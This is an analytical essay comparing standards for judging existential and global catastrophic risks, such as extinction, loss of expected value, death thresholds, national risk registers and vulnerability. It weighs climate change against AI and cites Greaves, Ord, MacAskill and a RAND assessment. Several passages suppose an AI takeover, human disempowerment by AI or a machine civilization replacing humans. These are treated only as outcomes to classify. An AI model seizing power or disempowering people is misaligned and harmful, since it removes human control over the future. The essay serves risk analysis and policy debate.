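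Only the last row is a clear case of the partial loss that worries MacAskill and Assadi. Someone could therefore vote for better futures either to prevent small permanent losses or because they follow maxipok and worry mainly about a permanent dictatorship.

AI made the result even harder to interpret. One participant quoted in *Discussion thread existential choices debate week* placed nearly all the existential risk from AI on the "better futures" side, because the machines would survive even if all humans died. Fin Moorhouse likewise told Tremlett's symposium that the chance of literal extinction this century, in the debate's sense, was much less than 1 per cent. Neither claimed that an AI takeover would be harmless.

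The same work may also both help prevent extinction and improve the future if we survive. A reader of Tremlett's announcement compared an AI takeover to a serious car crash, which we want to avoid both because it might kill us and because surviving it might leave us much worse off. According to *Existential Choices Debate Week*, participants kept asking what anyone could do to improve the future besides helping to ensure humanity survives.

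Preventing extinction has the practical advantage that almost everyone supports it. Governments that disagree about religion and democracy can still agree to stop a virus from killing everyone, but they would find it much harder to agree on which values should last forever. Tyler John, an AI researcher and grantmaker, told the symposium that trajectory changes could look like long-term power grabs by people with particular values. He called this view cynical and oversimplified, but said it was roughly his own.

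This criticism applies less to some of MacAskill and Assadi's proposals. Requiring countries to renew a treaty, for example, keeps a decision open without determining the result. But a campaign to give people with "better" moral views a larger share of space would be what John describes, and its supporters could be wrong about which views are better.

MacAskill accepts that preventing extinction has more support, but he thinks this makes work on better futures more neglected and so more valuable. He also remembers when work on AI takeover and engineered diseases seemed hopeless, before years of research and new organizations made both more tractable. He thinks the same could happen with work on better futures. This is a reason to fund early research, though his examples are both successes, and other areas may have stayed as hopeless as they looked.

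Some longtermists have already changed their priorities. MacAskill surveyed people at a meeting on existential security in February 2026 and reported the results in reply to Hutchinson. They ranked AI-enabled concentration of human power first, misaligned AI second and biological risks fifth. Only 16 people answered, and he warned that they were probably not representative. The nine areas they ranked did not include climate change.

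## Other standards for comparing risks

Someone who rejects the maturity standard still needs a way to compare climate change with AI. Researchers and governments use at least five other standards. These standards differ in which outcomes they count and how much one must know to apply them, so a person may reasonably prefer a cruder standard because it is easier to apply.

### Premature extinction

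The simplest alternative counts only extinction. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, first consider defining an existential catastrophe as "an event which causes the end of existence of our descendants". Greaves finds that the best definition of this kind is "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". Under her wording, people who had moved to another planet would not be extinct, and our disappearance would count as extinction even if unrelated aliens survived.

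To use extinction risk as the standard, we need to know how likely it is that everyone will die, but not whether survivors would rebuild or what makes a future good. It is also easy to explain. Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommend saying "extinction risk" instead of "existential risk" when we mean extinction, as does *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*.

Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian minister, builds his argument around extinction in a lecture published as the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026). He adds a survival term, S, to a standard formula for the welfare of a society over time:

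W = E ∫ e^(−ρt) u(c_t) S_t dt

Here u(c_t) is the wellbeing people get from consumption at time t, ρ is the discount rate, and E is the expected value. S is 1 while humanity survives and 0 afterwards. A depression lowers consumption for some years, but extinction reduces everything after it to zero. Leigh adds that a disaster from which nobody could recover might belong in the same category as extinction.

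Cotton-Barratt and Ord give an example that shows why someone might want to count more than extinction. A totalitarian regime takes over the world and nobody can escape it. After thousands of years, a supervolcano ruins farming for decades, and everyone dies. Most of the damage happened when the regime took over, since something was bound to cause extinction eventually, but if only extinction counts, the catastrophe is the eruption.

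Greaves gives the example of extreme warming, which might permanently reduce the number of people the Earth can support without hastening extinction. Billions of people who could have lived in each later century would then never exist, but this would not count as a loss under the extinction standard.

### A large loss of expected value

Cotton-Barratt and Ord prefer to define an existential catastrophe as "an event which causes the loss of a large fraction of ...". Greaves develops this idea into a test that uses immediate extinction as its benchmark. An event, C, is an existential catastrophe if:

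V − V_C > α(V − V_X)

V is the expected value of the future before the event, V_C is its expected value if the event happens, and V_X is its expected value if humanity immediately and painlessly goes extinct. The fraction α is the cut-off, such as 50 or 90 per cent.

The test uses only differences between values, so adding 1,000 to every value would not affect the result. People who use the test therefore don't have to agree on which futures have zero value.

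They do have to estimate the probability and value of every important kind of future, which no other standard here requires. They also have to decide which kind of probability to use. Cotton-Barratt and Ord have objective probabilities in mind. Greaves leans towards the probabilities that our evidence supports, but thinks others could reasonably choose differently.

The test also has to reflect Greaves's earlier point that learning of a catastrophe is different from causing one. Suppose people under a dictatorship think there is a 40 per cent chance that nobody can ever overthrow it. If the future is worth 100 if someone can and nothing if nobody can, its expected value is 60. If they then find proof that nobody can and simply update their beliefs, the expected value falls to zero, and the discovery itself seems to pass the test. Greaves would instead ask how the discovery changes the world.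 It doesn't make the dictatorship any stronger, so on her method the expected value stays at 60.

Under this standard, we should compare risks by how much value is lost, because counting catastrophes can be misleading. Cotton-Barratt and Ord say that if a dictatorship takes over and the last hope of escape later disappears, two existential catastrophes have happened. Suppose the takeover reduces the future's value from 100 to 5, and the defeat of the last rebels reduces it from 5 to zero. Each event destroys at least 95 per cent of the remaining value, but the takeover destroys 19 times as much as the rebels' defeat.

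The test gives the wrong results if the future is expected to be worse than extinction. Suppose the future contains so much suffering that its expected value is 20 units below that of immediate extinction. V − V_X is then −20, so with a cut-off of 50 per cent, an event counts as an existential catastrophe if it causes a loss greater than −10. An event that changes nothing counts, because it causes a loss of zero, but extinction doesn't, because it causes a loss of −20. Greaves accepts that her approach picks out very bad events only if premature extinction is enormously bad, and says that people who don't think it is would probably need a different benchmark.

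### Why "potential" adds nothing

Bostrom and Ord define existential catastrophe in terms of the loss of humanity's potential. Greaves considers three meanings of "potential" and concludes that only one works.

If potential means the value of the best future that is still possible, a dictatorship with a 1 per cent chance of being overthrown doesn't reduce our potential, as in the escape-hatch case. Potential could instead mean how well things would go if humanity followed the best possible course from now on. On this meaning, a world dictatorship might hardly reduce our potential, because it would end tomorrow if all its officials resigned. But many existential catastrophes are terrible because we don't expect people to behave well afterwards.

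The remaining meaning takes account of how likely each future is, given how people will probably behave. This is just expected value, so Greaves thinks using that term in the definition is less confusing.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggested to Greaves that a purely descriptive definition might help researchers discuss existential risk in scientific settings where they are discouraged from making value judgements. Greaves thinks researchers can do this without changing the definition. Value judgements can explain why an event, such as an AI-enabled dictatorship, is worth studying, and scientists can then study it in ordinary descriptive terms.

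Greaves points out that using a descriptive definition to help people who disagree about values would only move their disagreement. They could agree that the happy plateau is an existential catastrophe and then argue about whether it is bad, whereas under an evaluative definition they would agree that existential catastrophes are terrible and argue about whether the plateau is one. She doesn't think either argument is clearly more useful than the other.

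### Global catastrophe by deaths or damage

A standard based on deaths avoids most of these problems. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* notes that Bostrom and Milan Ćirković use "global catastrophic risk" loosely for a risk of "serious damage to human well-being on a global scale". Other researchers have set death thresholds, such as the tenth of the world's population that Ord mentioned or the quarter used in *Climate Endgame*.

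With eight billion people alive, these thresholds are 800 million and two billion deaths. To apply them, we need to estimate only how many people a disaster would kill, not how it would affect the next million years. But every threshold is partly arbitrary, and the standard doesn't distinguish killing half of humanity from killing everyone, since both exceed the threshold. It also misses losses that involve few deaths, such as a permanent dictatorship.

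The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, a US law that appears in GovInfo's *Domestic Security*, defines existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". Global catastrophic risk covers events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". A collapse from which civilization never recovered would therefore be a global catastrophe under the Act, but not an existential one. The Act sets no numerical threshold for how large a setback must be or how long it must last.

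Other official definitions differ. The United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction's definition is close to the maturity standard because it includes events that lead to "either human extinction or the irreversible end of development".

The Act requires a new report every ten years, and according to FindLaw the report must include expert estimates of the cumulative risk. The Department of Homeland Security asked a research centre run by RAND, a policy research organization, for the assessment required by the Act. The resulting report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), covers AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics, supervolcanoes, and asteroids and comets.

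Willis and colleagues think 2°C of warming is likely and would be catastrophic locally and regionally, but not globally. They put the chance of more than 4°C at under 1 per cent and say this much warming could be catastrophic. Halstead gave about a 5 per cent chance of 4°C, though the two estimates may not cover the same period.

They give no probability for an AI catastrophe. They say its likelihood is "deeply uncertain" and depends partly on what people decide to do, and that researchers have little empirical evidence or rigorous modelling. They expect AI to make nuclear war, pandemics and climate change more dangerous, and they include human disempowerment among its possible results. Benjamin Boudreaux, a co-author, told a RAND event that "like climate change, AI might be a slow-moving catastrophe" that weakens the institutions and agency people need for a meaningful life. A threshold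 based on deaths could miss such harm.

Willis and colleagues compare the six dangers by how far the damage would spread and how good the evidence is, rather than ranking them by expected loss. They recommend making plans where the evidence is adequate and paying for research where it isn't. This is sensible for a danger that researchers can study in advance, but it works less well if clear evidence might come only when it is too late. However, they also want governments to adapt their planning to uncertainties that nobody can resolve.

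### Likelihood and impact over a few years

National risk registers usually score each hazard on how likely it is in the next few years and how much damage a plausible bad case would do. Officials use the scores to decide how to prepare, including how many hospital beds or emergency generators the country needs. They can often base the scores on records of past floods, epidemics and power cuts.

The short period makes rare disasters look minor. Willis and colleagues put the chance of a supereruption at about 6.7 in 100,000 each year, which is one in 3,000 over five years but nearly 50 per cent over 10,000 years. An official who updates the register every five years will find the eruption near the bottom every time, even though the danger persists from one generation to the next.

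The scoring can hide them too, because the points bear little relation to the expected number of deaths. Suppose officials score likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. A flood that scores 5 for likelihood and 3 for impact gets 15 points, while a disaster that would kill everyone, with 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact, gets only 5. If the top impact score starts at 1,000 deaths, a disaster that kills 2,000 people gets the same impact score as extinction.

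Climate change fits badly in a national risk register because most of the damage from carbon dioxide released in the next five years will come later. A register can include the next heatwave or flood, but it will understate the value of preventing warming at the end of the century. AI risk also fits badly, because nobody has a reliable estimate of its likelihood. Officials may leave it out or give it a middling score that looks more precise than it is. A national register may also leave out deaths abroad, which make up most of the harm in any global disaster.

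### Vulnerability and exposure

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, think researchers pay too much attention to single spectacular hazards. They borrow a formula from the study of disasters:

Risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

A major earthquake is a hazard. A city is vulnerable if its buildings would collapse, and exposed if it stands in an earthquake zone. A disaster requires all three. Similarly, a modest shock could bring down a fragile civilization, while a robust one might survive something much worse. Liu, Lauta and Maas call these slower paths to ruin "boring apocalypses".

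This approach can lead to different priorities. Suppose ten hazards each have a 1 per cent chance of striking this century, and each would have a 10 per cent chance of causing collapse if it struck, because electricity grids everywhere share a weakness. The total risk of collapse is about 1 per cent. Eliminating one hazard lowers it to about 0.9 per cent, while halving the weakness in the grids lowers it to about 0.5 per cent. Someone who ranked the hazards one by one might overlook the grids.

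Liu and colleagues divide vulnerabilities by their source. Some are part of being human, such as our constant need for food and air. Others exist because people have failed to act, for example by not building a defence against asteroids. People also create vulnerabilities through what they do, as when farmers around the world rely on a few staple crops. Some vulnerabilities are deliberate, as when nuclear powers stay ready to launch as soon as they receive a warning. They accept a higher risk of accidental war because they think this readiness makes their threats more credible.

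Liu and colleagues apply the same thinking to AI. Governments could use AI surveillance to catch someone engineering a pandemic. The same system could help a totalitarian regime find its opponents, or reveal the location of nuclear weapons that a country relies on to deter attack. AI can therefore reduce one existential risk while increasing others, which a single figure for "AI risk" would hide. They also worry that politicians might pay for a simple technical fix, such as more research on AI safety, and use it as an excuse to avoid harder institutional reforms.

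Shahar Avin and colleagues proposed a related classification in 2018. They classify disasters by which critical systems they would damage, how the damage would spread around the world, and why people would fail to prevent or limit it. An asteroid, a supereruption and a nuclear war have different causes, but all three could block sunlight and ruin harvests. A way of producing food without sunlight would help after any of them.

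The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks report 2026* (2026) likewise says that governments can't deal with climate change and the military use of AI separately. This is a good reason to study how the two interact, but it doesn't show which should get more money.

The main weakness of this approach is in ranking risks. There is no common unit for dependence on wheat and distrust of governments, so the formula is more useful as a checklist than as a calculation. Another problem is that almost anything can count as a vulnerability. Liu and colleagues accept that vulnerability matters little for the most extreme hazards, such as a physics experiment that destroyed our part of space. The same might be true of a hostile superintelligence powerful enough to defeat any defence, but people can still strengthen institutions before anyone builds one.

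### The same cases under each standard

The table applies the maturity standard and five alternatives to the same outcomes. The first four rows show whether each outcome counts as the kind of catastrophe that the standard defines. The last two standards don't classify outcomes this way, so their rows show how someone using them would treat each outcome.

| Standard | Everyone dies early | A billion climate deaths, then full recovery | Happy society that never advances | Advanced machine civilization with no conscious beings | Permanent 5% loss after maturity |
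|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maturity standard | Yes | No | Yes | No, if the machines count as humanity | No |
| Premature extinction | Yes | No | Not until everyone dies | Yes, if only sentient life counts | No |
| Large loss of expected value | Yes, if the future looked good | No | Depends on what people expected before | Yes, if it is worth nothing | No |
| Global catastrophe by deaths | Yes | Yes at 10%, no at 25% | Not until everyone dies | Yes, if enough people die | No |
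| Risk register | Severe, but usually unlikely in the period | Include the part that could happen in the period | Leave out | Include any deaths likely in the period | Leave out |
| Vulnerability and exposure | Ask how one hazard could reach everyone | Ask why food supplies failed | Ask what stops people changing course | Ask which safeguards failed | Ask why nobody can repair the loss |

A billion deaths is 12.5 per cent of the world's population, so the climate disaster falls between the two published thresholds. It doesn't count under the maturity and extinction standards, because people survive and recover. It also fails Greaves's test by a wide margin if there will be 10¹⁶ future lives, since a billion is one ten-millionth of that number. Its place in a risk register depends mostly on how soon it could happen.

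The happy society fails the maturity standard as soon as it becomes permanently stuck. Under the extinction standard, nothing goes wrong for a billion years, and then everyone dies because they can't leave the Earth. Their deaths may count as premature, since a society with better technology could have moved elsewhere. Cotton-Barratt and Ord's problem arises again here, because the extinction standard places the catastrophe at the final disaster rather than at the event that made it inevitable.

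Whether the plateau is a catastrophe under Greaves's test depends on what people could have expected instead. Suppose a mature civilization would be worth ten times as much as the happy society, and humanity had a 50 per cent chance of reaching maturity and otherwise would have died out at once. The expected value of the future was five times that of the happy society. Getting stuck at the happy society loses 80 per cent of that value, which meets the 50 per cent cut-off but not the 90 per cent one. If the chance of maturity was 10 per cent, getting stuck loses nothing in expectation. On Bostrom's larger estimates, though, a mature civilization would be worth so much more that even a tiny chance of reaching it would make the plateau a catastrophe.

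A society might also fail to advance without any particular event causing it. Greaves notes that we could call settling space an "existential eucatastrophe", an event that greatly increases the expected value of the future, without calling it a catastrophe if we never settle space. Such a failure isn't an event in the ordinary sense. The maturity standard, by contrast, is usually applied to permanent stagnation whether or not anyone can say when it began.

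Whether the machine civilization counts as an existential catastrophe can depend on a definition's exact wording. Under the US Act, the death of every human being is existential, whatever replaces us. The phrase "our descendants" might include the machines, while Greaves's phrase "sentient life" excludes them. Ord's position is harder to determine. *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes him as saying that "humanity" should include any new kinds of moral agents we create. Under that wording, a machine that could respond to moral reasons without feeling anything might count as humanity, though Ord could still think that our potential had been destroyed.

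Greaves's test avoids this argument about membership by measuring how much value is left. If unconscious machines are worth nothing and will never create anyone whose life is worth living, their takeover leaves nothing of value. But Greaves points out that they might create large numbers of beings with very good lives, in which case the takeover need not be an existential catastrophe. Under a standard based on deaths, the result depends on how the machines took over. If people gradually stopped having children and nobody died early, the takeover would not meet any threshold of deaths.

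The permanent 5 per cent loss doesn't count under any of the first four standards. Greaves's test excludes it only because of her cut-off, since applying the test already involves calculating that 5 per cent of the future's value has gone. Someone who drops the cut-off can compare that loss directly with a chance of extinction, as MacAskill and Assadi do when they separate an action's effect on survival from its effect on the quality of the future.

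### Which standard for which decision

A philanthropist choosing a cause has good reason to use expected value without a cut-off. Donors can act on their own moral views, accept a high chance of failure and pay for work that governments neglect. They also need to compare small improvements, such as a slightly lower risk of extinction and a slightly better constitution, which a yes-or-no standard can't do. A donor who gives no weight to people who may never exist can use the same method but count only people who are alive now or will exist whatever the donor does.

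Such a donor would still have to judge how much difference the money would make. When the estimates are little more than guesses, it may be better to first fund research that could show which guesses are wrong.

A government writing a risk register has to protect particular citizens, justify its spending to people with many moral views, and tell hospitals what to expect next winter. Comparing risks by their likelihood and impact over a few years suits those purposes. But it would be a mistake to treat the register as a list of everything that matters. A government could keep a separate list of global catastrophic risks over 30 years, the period that Willis and colleagues cover, and mark which of them could cause extinction.

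As Shulman and Thornley argued, cost-benefit analysis could justify substantial spending on catastrophic risks without counting future generations. The Australian Treasury lecture cites a model by the economist Charles Jones. Some versions of it support spending 1 per cent of national income each year on reducing existential risk from AI, even if future generations are given no weight. In his baseline version, the figure is above 8 per cent. These results depend on the probability of catastrophe that Jones assumes, which nobody can measure for AI.

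Scientists choosing what to study are usually better off with descriptive outcomes, as Cremer and Kemp proposed, and the vulnerability approach. The vulnerability approach might lead a crop scientist to study whether several major grain regions could fail in the same year. Scientists still need some idea of what matters to choose among thousands of possible questions, so an expected-value estimate can help them find those whose answers would change a decision.

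### Using several standards together

Each standard misses something that another includes, which is a reason to use more than one. Someone who checks deaths as well as expected value will notice a disaster that kills a billion people and then ends. Someone who looks for vulnerabilities may find a cheap improvement that reduces several risks at once. People who disagree about the distant future can support a policy that does well under every standard, as preventing nuclear war probably would.

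These standards can disagree about which risk to prioritise. Suppose a government has to choose between working on risk A from earlier, a small chance of extinction, and risk B, a likely but survivable disaster. The maturity, extinction and expected-value standards will usually favour A. A count of expected deaths among people now alive may favour B, and so may a risk register if B could happen soon.

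Counting the standards that support each option would favor extinction by three to two. But those three overlap heavily. If the government dropped the extinction standard because expected value already covers it, the count would be tied, so the result depends on which standards are on the list.

The government could instead decide how many deaths today are as bad as losing 1 per cent of the future's value. This exchange rate would give it a rule, but the rule would be a new single standard, and people would disagree about the rate for the same reasons they disagreed before. Giving each standard a share of the budget avoids the need for an exchange rate, but somebody still has to set the shares.
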